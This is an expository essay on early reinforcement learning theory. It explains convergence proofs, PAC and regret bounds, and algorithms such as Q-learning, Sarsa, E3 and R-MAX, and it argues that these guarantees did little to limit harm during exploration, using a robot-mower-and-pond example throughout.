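# Performance guarantees and safety guarantees in early reinforcement learning theory

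## The learning problem and two kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program, called the learner or the agent, takes an action, observes what follows, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. From about 1989 to 2010, theorists proved that several learning algorithms learn good behaviour, and later proved how fast they learn it. Several later researchers have argued that these theorems mostly did not limit the harm a learner might do along the way.

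### States, actions and return

Theorists usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a robot mower works in a garden that slopes down to a pond. We can model this with two states, on the grass and in the pond. On the grass, the mower can mow either the level ground or the bank. Mowing the level ground earns a reward of 1 and leaves the mower on the grass. Mowing the bank, where the grass is longer, earns 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the mower slides into the pond and earns 0. No action gets it out, so every later step also earns 0. A state with low reward and no way out, like the pond, is called a trap.

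A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Two policies matter in the garden: always mow the level ground, or always mow the bank. To compare them one adds up the rewards, and the usual sum is the discounted return,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, an average over everything chance might do.

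The level-ground policy has the value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The bank policy has the value V on the grass. A pass along the bank succeeds with probability 0.9, in which case the mower receives a reward of 2 and is back where it started one step later. So V = 0.9 × (2 + 0.9V), which gives about 9.47, slightly less than the value of the level-ground policy.

If γ is lowered to 0.8, the level-ground policy is worth 5 and the bank policy about 6.43, so the optimal policy is to mow the bank on every pass. Under that policy the mower is certain to end up in the pond eventually, on average on the tenth pass. This result follows correctly from the objective of maximising expected return. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes that objective as risk-neutral because it neglects the variance of the rewards.

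The owner could penalize the slide, and any penalty above 4 would make the level ground optimal again. Choosing such penalties well is a problem of reward design, which is separate from how a learner behaves under a given reward. The penalty also can't prevent the first slide if the mower starts with no knowledge of the garden, because the mower discovers the penalty only by sliding into the pond.

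That is the difficulty with exploration, which means taking actions to learn about the environment rather than because they look best now. A mower that has never tried the bank has no data on the reward there. A common but crude method is to take a random action on a fixed share of steps. If that share is one in ten, and half of the random actions fall on the bank, the mower has a 1 in 200 risk of getting wet on every step, and its chance of staying dry for 1,000 steps is below 1 per cent. The risk is the same even after the mower has learned that the level ground is better. Most exploration methods are, as García and Fernández put it, "blind to the risk of actions".

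### Performance, reliability and safety

A performance guarantee is a theorem about how good a learner's behaviour becomes, how soon, or how much reward it loses while learning. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, listed the measures then in use. One was eventual convergence to optimal behaviour, which they called "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", since a learner that quickly reaches 99 per cent of the optimum may be preferable to one that reaches the optimum slowly. Another was the speed of reaching near-optimal behaviour, along with the related measure of performance after a given time. They thought regret was more appropriate, which is the reward an optimal policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected.

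They preferred regret for a reason that bears on safety. An algorithm that tries to reach the optimum as fast as possible, they wrote, "may incur unnecessarily large penalties during the learning period", and regret counts a mistake whenever it happens. They recognised that mistakes made during learning matter, but they measured those mistakes by lost reward, and none of the measures on their list counts harmful events as such.

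Chance enters these theorems, because an unlucky run of observations can mislead any learner. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives one standard form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is within ε of optimal after a stated number of episodes, where an episode is one run of fixed length from a starting state. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The number ε is a tolerance. The number δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, write a version that counts mistakes:

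P(N_ε > F) ≤ δ

Here N_ε is the number of episodes in which the learner's policy falls short of the optimum by more than ε, and F is a bound that grows only polynomially in problem size, 1/ε, and log(1/δ). Reliability is the confidence 1 − δ that the learner performs as the theorem states.

A learner can reliably find a near-optimal policy and still be dangerous. In the mower example with γ = 0.9, the bank policy is worth 9.47 and the optimal policy is worth 10. If the tolerance ε is 1, a learner that settles on the bank policy satisfies Steier's form of the guarantee. Even if δ were one in a million, the mower would still end in the pond, because δ is the chance that the learned policy is worth less than 9, not the chance that the mower slides.

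A smaller ε rules out the bank policy but lengthens the learning period. In the result Steier cites for finite MDPs, the best achievable number of episodes grows as SAH³/ε² for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, that comes to 20,000 episodes before constants and logarithmic factors, and halving ε quadruples it. Steier recommends guarantees of this form for settings such as clinical trials, where thousands of harmful treatments would be unacceptable while an algorithm converges. This recommendation is only partly convincing, because a bound on the quality of the final policy is useful but does not by itself protect the patients treated during those 20,000 episodes.

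Regret does cover the learning period, but it is a sum, so a few disasters and many small losses can add up to the same total. Dann and colleagues use the example of drug treatment, where rare severe complications are not equivalent to frequent minor side effects. They also point out that regret bounds grow with the number of episodes, so an algorithm with an optimal bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. Their own stronger criterion, which bounds the number of mistakes at every tolerance at once, rules this out but still allows a finite number of worst treatments.

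A safety guarantee limits the harmful events themselves. A useful one specifies the event, the period and the probability. "With probability at least 0.99 the mower stays out of the pond for its first 10,000 steps" is a guarantee about learning if the mower is still learning during those steps. "The finished policy never mows the bank" is a guarantee about use, and the mower may have slid into the pond any number of times before the policy was finished. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an early published example, motivated by a robot helicopter learning to fly. It calls a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the helicopter, it can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. Here δ is the probability of success, so a large δ is good, whereas in the PAC literature δ is the probability of failure.

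Safety without performance is easy to achieve, because a mower can avoid the pond by staying in the shed, but then it cuts no grass. Computer scientists who verify programs similarly distinguish safety properties (nothing bad happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens), and they want programs to have both.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, distinguish two ways to model harm. One adds a constraint to the task of maximising reward, such as a limit on how often the mower may slide. The other keeps reward as the sole objective and represents disasters as traps or enormous negative rewards, so that a learner that meets one cannot score well. Under the second approach, a strong enough performance guarantee would also be a guarantee against disaster. To read an old theorem this way, we still need to check whether its assumptions allow disasters to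 occur.

### The 2015 definition of safe reinforcement learning

Later papers most often repeat the definition of safe reinforcement learning from García and Fernández's survey. The survey defines it as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems that also call for, during learning "and/or" deployment, reasonable performance "and/or" respect for safety constraints.

The two "and/or"s make this definition very broad. It allows nine combinations, since a method may secure reasonable performance, respect for constraints, or both, and may do so during learning, in deployment, or throughout. The strictest reading requires the mower to earn a decent return and stay out of the pond from its first step to its last, while the loose reading requires only that it mow reasonably well once it has finished learning. An ordinary performance guarantee can satisfy the loose reading, so much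 of the early theory was already about safe reinforcement learning in that sense.

Current work covers the same range. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), a paper on controlling flexible bus routes, cites the 2015 definition as a widely adopted one among several formal meanings of safety, but follows a different line of work, which aims to ensure that a new policy performs no worse than the old one when deployed. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with constraints during training. It argues that when dynamics are uncertain, every interaction is to some degree exploratory and may end in catastrophe. Both papers fit the 2015 definition of safe reinforcement learning, but a proof that a new policy performs no worse than the old one would not prove that the constraints hold during training, or vice versa.

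The broad definition suits a survey meant to collect a scattered literature, but a narrower one is better for judging what a theorem achieves. In the narrower sense, a safety guarantee limits harmful events, and one has to specify whether it does so during learning, in use, or both.

### Two doors

A very small environment is enough to compare the guarantees. The learner starts in a state with two doors, and its only decision is which one to go through. The step through the door earns no reward. Every later step earns a reward of 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other, forever, because neither room has an exit. When it chooses, the learner has no information about which door is which.

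Strictly speaking, these are two MDPs, one with the good room on the left and one with it on the right, and the learner may be in either. With γ = 0.9, a learner already in the good room gets a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The start state is one step away from that room, so its optimal value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Choosing the other door gives a return of 0.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the same example under the name "Heaven or Hell", with one action that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), has an earlier example with two environments and a trap, which Leike credits to a 2005 work by Marcus Hutter. Liaw and Plaut describe a harsher variant in which the good action has unbounded positive reward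 and the bad one unbounded negative reward. Rewards of 0 and 1 are closer to the early theory, which generally assumed bounded rewards. With these rewards, the bad room is a mild trap because it gives no reward and destroys nothing, but the 0 could also represent a wrecked machine without changing the arithmetic.

### The historical claim

The claim to test is that from about 1989 to 2010 reinforcement learning theory supplied performance guarantees and largely left out safety guarantees. Moldovan and Abbeel made this claim in 2012, writing that most existing exploration algorithms "completely ignore safety issues". More precisely, they wrote that most had strong exploration guarantees, but that these guarantees assumed every state is reachable from every other under some policy. An MDP with this property is called communicating, although Moldovan and Abbeel, like many writers on safety,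 call it "ergodic". Neither the garden with the pond nor the two-door example has this property. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, contains the same complaint, that much of the field "assumes away the problem" by studying only communicating environments. Liaw and Plaut extend the complaint to nearly all work on sequential decisions, arguing that if a learner can make up for any error later, it can ignore risk and simply try everything.

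This objection combines two separate criticisms, that the early theorems set no limit on harmful events and that they held only in environments where no mistake is final. A theorem that held in a garden with a pond but set no limit on slides would be open only to the first. Each of the early guarantees therefore needs checking against both.

The sources are also not entirely independent. Liaw and Plaut cite Moldovan and Abbeel for the observation, and each of these papers makes it while proposing a remedy, which a stark picture of earlier work helps to justify. The list that Kaelbling and colleagues drew up in 1996 is better evidence in one respect, because they were describing their own field as it then stood and had no safety method to promote. Their list gives the claim limited support. García and Fernández's bibliography is evidence against the stronger claim that nobody thought about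 risk at all, since it includes work on risk-sensitive decisions from as early as 1972.

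## Guarantees of convergence in the limit

The first guarantees for reinforcement learning were proofs of eventual convergence, which Kaelbling and colleagues found reassuring but useless in practice. The best known concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis.

### The Q-learning rule

Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each state-action pair. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Once the entries are correct, the best action in each state is the one with the highest entry. The learner never needs to work out the transition probabilities.

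In the mower's garden with γ = 0.9, the correct entry for mowing the level ground is 10. The correct entry for the bank is the value of one pass along it, followed by level ground if the mower stays dry, which is 0.9 × (2 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.9. A single pass along the bank therefore lowers the expected return by only 0.1, even though it carries a 10 per cent risk of ending in the pond.

The table starts with arbitrary numbers. After each step the learner corrects one entry:

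Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The term in square brackets is a new estimate of the return, the actual reward plus the table's current estimate of everything after it. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose all entries start at 0 and the step sizes for successive tries of an action are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first pass over the level ground earns a reward of 1 and raises its entry to 0.5. On the second pass, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, and the entry rises to about 0.82.

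Because the rule takes the maximum, it estimates the value of acting optimally from s′ onwards, whatever the mower does next. Methods that learn about one policy while following another are called off-policy.

### The convergence theorem

In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that when the learner keeps a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1. They assumed a finite MDP, bounded rewards, and conditions on the step sizes and on how often the learner tries each action.

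For every state-action pair, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … qualifies. The first condition lets the learner correct any starting error, however large, and the second lets random variation in outcomes average out. With a constant step size of 0.1, the entry for the bank would drop by a tenth every time the mower slid into the pond and would never settle. With 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, the steps shrink so fast that the entry could stop short of the correct value.

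The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often, which Watkins and Dayan called the most important condition. Their proof uses this condition to analyze an artificial game played with a stack of cards, each recording one experience, with the oldest at the bottom. To take an action in some state, a player works down from the top to the first card that records that action in that state, then flips a coin whose probability of heads equals the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there, and continues with only the cards underneath. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps looking. A player who runs out of cards receives the table's starting entry.

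The entries in the Q-learning table are exactly the optimal values of this game. As the stack grows, the game's probabilities and rewards approach those of the real environment, so the entries approach the correct values. This requires that the stack keep gaining cards for every action in every state. If the mower stopped trying the bank after ten passes, the game would always reflect the chance results of those ten passes.

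In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (1994), Tsitsiklis proved convergence under more general conditions by treating Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, an older theory of how to solve equations from noisy measurements. Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh published a similar proof in the same year. Both proofs still required every action to be tried infinitely many times in every state.

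### Repeating harmful actions

For the mower, this condition means mowing the bank infinitely many times. Watkins and Dayan conceded that the condition might look strong, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. They were right if "guarantee" means certainty. After any finite number of passes, the mower may have been unusually lucky or unlucky on the bank, and only more passes can correct the error. A learner that is allowed a small probability of error can stop after finitely many passes, and the later theorems with finite-time bounds rely on this.

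Even then, the number of harmful tries can be large. Suppose the mower already knows that being on the grass is worth 10, and only needs to learn whether the bank is better or worse than the level ground. Each pass along the bank gives an estimate of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. These estimates average 9.9, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The mower has to tell 9.9 from 10. Reducing the standard error of its average to 0.1 takes (3.3/0.1)² = 1,089 passes, about 109 of which end in the pond. It would still have roughly a one in six chance of ranking the two actions wrongly.

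The mower also can't get out of the pond by itself, so it can't make 1,089 passes unless someone keeps pulling it out. Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows for this, because it does not require each experience to begin where the previous one ended. A simulator can restart the mower on the grass as often as necessary. A real mower left to itself will slide in once and never try anything on the grass again, so the condition fails and the theorem no longer applies. The condition also fails in the two-door example, because the learner can go through only one door and the theorem would need it to go through both infinitely often.

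Both criticisms from the previous section apply here, although the one about traps needs a qualification. The theorem sets no limit on harmful events, and it covers environments with traps only if something outside the environment keeps rescuing the learner.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee how accurate the entries will be at any particular time. If the mower stays on the level ground and uses the step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, the entry for the level ground is still only about 7.4 after a million passes, when the correct value is 10. Other step sizes that meet the conditions are faster, but the theorem doesn't limit how long they take either.

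Convergence of the table also does not mean that behaviour improves. A mower that picks its actions at random forever meets the requirement of infinitely many tries, provided someone returns it to the grass whenever it slides into the pond. Its table converges to the correct values, which show that the level ground is better, but the mower still mows the bank on half of its passes and slides into the pond on one pass in twenty.

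### Exploration that fades

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) tried to close this gap in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. They wrote that earlier convergence results provided "no useful guidance for selecting actions during learning". They wanted the learner's behaviour to become optimal as well as its table of values.

Their solution was to reduce exploration over time without ever stopping it. They called such a scheme GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The learner must try every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and in the limit it must always pick the action with the highest entry.

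A simple rule satisfies both requirements. On its nth visit to a state, the learner takes a random action with probability c/n, where c is a constant between 0 and 1, and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. Random actions become rarer because c/n shrinks to zero. But the sum c/1 + c/2 + c/3 + … is infinite, so an extended form of the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that the learner never stops taking random actions.

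When the mower acted at random on a fixed one step in ten, its chance of staying dry for 1,000 steps was below 1 per cent. If instead c = 0.5 and the mower already ranks the level ground first, its risk of sliding on step n is 0.5/n × 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.025/n. Multiplying the chances of staying dry on each step gives about 83 per cent for 1,000 steps and about 70 per cent for a million.

This reduces harm, but Singh and colleagues did not prove a bound on harm, and the calculation depends on the mower ranking the two actions correctly. With so few random tries, the mower might make a couple of lucky passes along the bank, rank the bank first, and keep choosing it until it slid. Even with the correct ranking, the mower will eventually slide with probability 1, because the risks 0.025/n also add up to infinity.

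Singh and colleagues also assumed a communicating MDP, in which every state can be reached from every other, explaining that effective learning typically requires many visits to every state. Their results therefore don't cover a mower that gets stuck in a pond unless someone pulls it out.

### Walking along a cliff

Singh and colleagues gave another motive for their work, a robot that learns in a dangerous environment. Some of its exploratory actions will turn out badly, so it may do better to avoid places where exploring is dangerous. Q-learning can't take this into account, because its update assumes that the learner will act optimally from the next state onwards. Sarsa, an algorithm from the mid-1990s, can. Its update replaces the maximum with the entry for the action that the learner really takes next:

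Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes in s′, and it may be chosen at random. Sarsa is therefore on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it follows, including its exploratory actions.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook illustrates the difference with a walk along a cliff. The learner moves up, down, left or right through a grid, from a start cell to a goal cell in the same row. The ten cells between them are the cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff earns −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Rewards are not discounted. The shortest safe route takes 13 steps, going up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal.

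Both algorithms take a random action on 10 per cent of steps. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route and walks along the edge. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid, where one random step down does no harm.

The learner acts at random with probability 0.1, and a random action is "down" one time in four, so the chance of stepping off at each of the ten edge cells is 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025. The chance of passing all ten safely is 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.78, which leaves a 22 per cent chance of at least one fall per episode. (This ignores detours and the start cell, where a random step to the right also leads into the cliff.) After a fall the learner must try again with the same risk, so it averages about 0.29 falls per episode. At a penalty of 100 points each, falls lose it about 29 points per episode, more than twice what it loses by walking the route itself.

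The textbook's experiment is consistent with this. Q-learning learns the values of the optimal policy but collects less reward per episode than Sarsa, because it sometimes falls off the cliff.

Sarsa was the safer algorithm in this experiment, but its caution depends on the settings. It keeps away from the edge because its own random steps could make it fall. Sutton and Barto note that if exploration gradually fades, both algorithms converge to the optimal policy, so Sarsa ends up on the edge as well. Sarsa also learns about the cliff by falling off it. If the penalty for a fall were much smaller than 100, the longer route might not be worth the extra steps even with 10 per cent exploration. Sarsa minimises the expected penalty from falls along with all other penalties, and it has no separate limit on how many falls are acceptable.

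Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa converges in two cases. With GLIE exploration, it converges to the optimal policy. If the learner instead keeps exploring forever, by ranking its actions and picking each rank with a fixed probability, Sarsa converges to the best policy available under that restriction. The second result supports the cautious route in the cliff example, because a learner that will always take occasional bad actions should plan for them. The proofs came 11 years after Watkins's thesis, and Singh and colleagues believed they were the first convergence proofs for any on-policy algorithm.

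### When learning diverges

All of these proofs assume that the learner stores its value estimates in a table, which is impractical for large problems. Backgammon, for example, has too many positions for a learner to visit each one even once. Programs for such problems instead estimate values with a function approximator, a formula with adjustable weights, such as a neural network. Changing a weight to correct the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. This lets the learner generalise, but it can also prevent learning altogether. Watkins's thesis already showed that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table.

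In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1995), Boyan and Moore showed how easily this happens. They gave the computer a complete model of each problem, so it did not have to learn by trial and error. They then used value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly recalculates the cost of reaching the goal from each state, but with a function approximator in place of the table.

One of Boyan and Moore's problems was to cross a square to its top right corner in short steps. The correct cost from a point (x, y) is a simple linear function, 20 − 10x − 10y. A linear formula found it after more than 500 rounds, which they attributed to luck. A quadratic formula diverged, although it can also represent the function exactly and fitted the data better in each round. It underestimated the cost in the corner furthest from the goal, and the next round of calculations used that underestimate,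 which lowered the estimates further. The resulting policy was "anti-optimal" because it led away from the goal. They reported results for eight combinations of problem and approximator, covering three problems, and four of them diverged.

"Generalization in Reinforcement Learning: Safely Approximating the Value Function" uses "safely" to mean without divergence. This sense is narrower than avoiding harm, but the two are connected because a robot whose estimates have diverged may move toward whatever its designers wanted it to avoid. Some form of stability is therefore needed before a learned policy can be safe to use.

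A smaller example shows how estimates can grow without limit. Suppose state A always leads to state B with reward 0, and B ends the episode, also with reward 0. The approximator has a single weight w and estimates the value of A as w and of B as 2w. Both states are worth 0, so the correct weight is 0. Let w start at 10, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1.

At A the estimate is 10, but the reward plus the discounted estimate for B is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. The learner therefore raises w by a tenth of the difference, to 10.8. This also raises the estimate for B to 21.6, so the difference at A grows. Each update at A multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 such updates w is about 22,000.

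Updates at B, by contrast, shrink w. The estimate at B is 2w and the outcome is 0. The standard rule scales each correction by how strongly the estimate depends on the weight, which for B is a factor of 2, so w falls by 0.1 × 2 × 2w = 0.4w. A learner that follows the episode from start to finish updates A and B once each, which multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648, and w soon approaches zero. A learner that updates A seven times for every update at B multiplies w by about 1.03 each round, and its estimates diverge.

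Whether learning works can therefore depend on how often the learner updates each state. Leemon Baird published another example of divergence in 1995, and researchers disagreed about how serious the problem was. Sutton (1995) replied to Boyan and Moore in a paper with the same main title, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. He reported good results on all the tasks they had tried and concluded that reinforcement learning could work robustly with function approximators, but he acknowledged that no strong theoretical results explained when it would.

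Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate of future reward towards the next reward plus the next estimate. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that it converges with probability 1 if the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, the learner evaluates a single fixed policy, and it updates states as often as that policy visits them in the long run. They also proved that learning can diverge without the last condition, which Sutton had already suggested was the important one.

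They also bounded the remaining error. In the simplest version of the method, the final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, or 10 times when γ = 0.9. The error measure gives more weight to frequently visited states, so a rare disaster has little effect on the bound, and the estimate for a state near the pond could be badly wrong if the policy seldom went there.

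The condition on visits also makes it harder to evaluate a dangerous policy safely. The natural way to avoid running that policy is to learn about it while following a cautious one, but convergence can then fail because the learner sees states at the wrong frequencies. The guarantee requires running the dangerous policy, either in the real environment or in a good enough simulator.

The theorem also did not cover much of what practitioners did. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built an example of a nonlinear approximator that diverges, though they described it as contrived and did not know whether neural networks could fail the same way. Their analysis also excluded learners that keep changing their policy as their estimates change, which is how reinforcement learning normally finds a good policy.

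For several years, then, researchers judged a learning algorithm's reliability by whether it converged. The 1998 paper *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* opens with a table of which algorithms were known to converge. Gordon published a partial result in 2000, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proving that the weights of a simple form of Sarsa may oscillate forever but can't grow without limit. This rules out the runaway estimates of the two-state example, but a mower whose weights oscillate could still keep switching between the level ground and the bank.

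## Guarantees that bound the number of mistakes

A convergence theorem describes what happens after infinitely many steps. In the 1990s theorists began instead to prove finite bounds on how many steps a learner needs, or how many mistakes it makes, before it acts near-optimally with high probability. They borrowed the form of these theorems from a theory of learning from examples, but had to adapt it several times because a program that acts can get into states it can't leave.

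### PAC learning and the reset button

Leslie Valiant proposed the original theory, PAC learning, in 1984. A program receives correctly labelled examples, such as photographs of lawn marked "firm" or "boggy", and produces a rule for labelling new photographs from the same source. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule mislabels at most a fraction ε of new photographs. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

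Training is harmless in this model because the program makes all its errors before it hands over its rule, and a wrong guess doesn't change which photograph comes next. Strehl and Littman (2008) point out in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* that in reinforcement learning, early decisions can greatly affect the rewards available later. They give an example essentially the same as the two-door one, in which the first action leads to one of two separate regions, one with generally large rewards and one with generally small ones.

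Claude-Nicolas Fiechter avoided the problem in 1994 by letting the learner reset to a start state. The learner works in trials of fixed length that all begin in that state, and it must find a near-optimal policy from there. Fiechter proved that a polynomial amount of experience is enough. In the two-door example, the learner tries one door, sees the reward, resets and tries the other, so by the third trial it knows which door to take.

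Strehl and Littman explain the button as a way to avoid "unfairly penalizing learners that make the wrong arbitrary first choice". The assumption is sensible for comparing algorithms fairly. For the mower, it means that the owner is standing by to pull it out of the pond and that a slide does no lasting damage. Resets also make learning easier, because they let a learner find a good policy after a number of steps that doesn't depend on the number of states, which is impossible in general without them.

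*Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an undated chronology on the blog hunch.net, lists Fiechter's paper as a precursor, separate from work on a single unbroken thread of experience. The earliest single-thread entry, a 1993 paper by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons, covers only deterministic environments. A result for general MDPs followed in 1998.

### How E3 works

That result was E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh presented in 1998 and published in journal form in 2002 as *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. In E3, the learner cannot reset to a start state at will. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, 1/ε, 1/δ, the largest reward and a time scale T. With discounting, T is roughly 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps ahead at which rewards still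 matter much. Without discounting, the learner tries to maximise its average reward per step, and T is the time a policy needs for its average reward to settle near its long-run value, which Kearns and Singh call the mixing time.

E3 divides states into known and unknown. A state becomes known once the learner has tried every action there often enough to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities accurately.

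1. In an unknown state, the learner takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering. Because the number of states is finite, some state must soon become known.
2. In a known state, the learner builds a model of the part of the environment it knows. The model keeps the estimated transitions between known states and sends every other transition to a single extra state with no exit.
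3. The learner computes the policy with the highest return over the next T steps in this model, with the extra state paying nothing. If that return is close to the best possible in the real environment, the learner exploits: it follows the policy, or, with discounting, stops and outputs it.
4. Otherwise it explores. It computes the policy most likely to reach the extra state within T steps, and follows that one. When the policy succeeds, the real learner is in an unknown state, and balanced wandering resumes.

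The proof must show that one of these two policies is always good enough. Over the next T steps, some of the optimal policy's possible paths stay among known states and others leave. If the paths that stay provide all but a small amount α of the optimal return, the learner can find an equally good policy in its model. Otherwise, the paths that leave must provide at least α. No single path can have a return above some maximum G, so the optimal policy must leave the known states with probability at least α/G.

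In the mower's garden, the average reward per step is at most 2. With α = 0.1, the optimal policy would therefore leave the known states at least one time in 20, and the exploration policy leaves at least as often. The learner either collects a near-optimal return or has a fair chance of gaining new data, and it can do so only a limited number of times before it knows every state.

Step 3 assumes that the learner knows the best possible return, which it normally doesn't. Kearns and Singh removed the assumption by making the learner explore whenever its chance of reaching an unknown state is high enough. They acknowledged that such a learner explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time, including the pond in the garden example, before it exploits at all. For practical use, they suggested a more balanced schedule, which would let the learner collect more reward while it is still exploring.

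E3 also ignores what it has learned about rewards when it computes the exploration policy. It gives the extra state the maximum payoff and every known state a payoff of zero. If the quickest way to an unvisited corner of the garden leads through a flower bed, the mower takes that route, whatever penalty it has recorded there.

Suppose the grass becomes known after 100 tries of each action. Balanced wandering alternates between the level ground and the bank, so the mower has to make 100 passes along the bank. Its chance of staying dry throughout is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so it will almost certainly end up in the pond before the grass is known.

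### Judging the learner from where it ends up

Kearns and Singh's theorem still holds for that mower because of how they defined success. They observed that a learner judged by its long-run average reward can recover from its "youthful mistakes", because a poor start hardly affects the average over a long enough run. Discounting gives the earliest rewards the most weight, so later success can't make up for an early loss. A learner that starts with no knowledge will make early mistakes, so no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal discounted return from the start.

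E3's guarantee for the discounted case is therefore weaker. The algorithm stops after a polynomial number of steps and outputs a policy that is near-optimal from the state it has reached. A mower in the pond would try each action there until the pond was known, then stop and output a policy. Every policy is worth 0 in the pond, so the mower's policy is optimal. The same goes for a learner behind the bad door.

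With average reward, whether a learner can recover from a mistake depends on whether it can leave the state it ends up in. For most of their paper, Kearns and Singh assumed that a policy's long-run average doesn't depend on where it starts. The garden violates this assumption, because the policy of mowing the level ground averages a reward of 1 when it starts on the grass and 0 when it starts in the pond. Near the end, they drop the assumption and offer two alternatives. One judges the learner from the state it has reached, as in the discounted case. The other compares the learner with the lowest long-run average that a policy achieves from any starting state.

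In the garden, the lowest average is 0 for every policy, because the pond is one of the possible starting states. The learner therefore only has to achieve at least 0 − ε, which it always does. Kearns and Singh describe the new standard as "a small and necessary change". It barely affects their proof, but it makes the theorem trivial in an environment with a trap like the pond.

### R-MAX and optimism

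*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) simplified E3 by removing the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. The learner always follows the best policy in its model, but the model is deliberately overoptimistic. In the model, any action the learner hasn't tried often enough leads to a fictitious state that gives the largest possible reward forever. Programmers already used "optimism in the face of uncertainty" as a rule of thumb, which Kaelbling and colleagues had classed as an ad hoc technique in 1996, and *R-max* justified it with a proof. The paper also extended the guarantee to two-player games, in which an opponent may block the learner's attempts to explore.

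The argument resembles the one for E3. The model overestimates the value of everything unknown, so the return it predicts is at least the true optimum. If the learner stays among actions it knows well, the model is accurate and the learner receives about the predicted return, which is near-optimal. It can fall well short only if it tries an action it doesn't know well, and then it gains data. The learner can't tell in advance which will happen, but either outcome is acceptable.

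The largest reward in the garden is 2, so with γ = 0.9 an unknown action is valued at 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Suppose again that an action becomes known after 100 tries, and that the mower starts with the level ground. After 100 passes, the value of the level ground is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, because in the model the mower can always try the bank next. The bank's value is still 20, so the mower goes along the bank on every pass until it has made 100 passes there or slid into the pond, which happens on average on the tenth pass. The mower that acted at random on one step in ten went along the bank on only one step in 20.

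A slide also doesn't immediately lower R-MAX's estimate for the bank, because R-MAX doesn't use its data on an action until the hundredth try. If the owner pulled the mower out after each slide, it would slide about ten times before the estimate changed.

Brafman and Tennenholtz discussed irreversible choices, using the example of a start state where one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value. They wrote that a learner without prior knowledge "cannot be expected to immediately guess" the right action. They concluded that a policy should be judged by its value from the worst starting state, which they called "the only reasonable choice". They added that their results were "primarily interesting" where every state remains reachable from every other.

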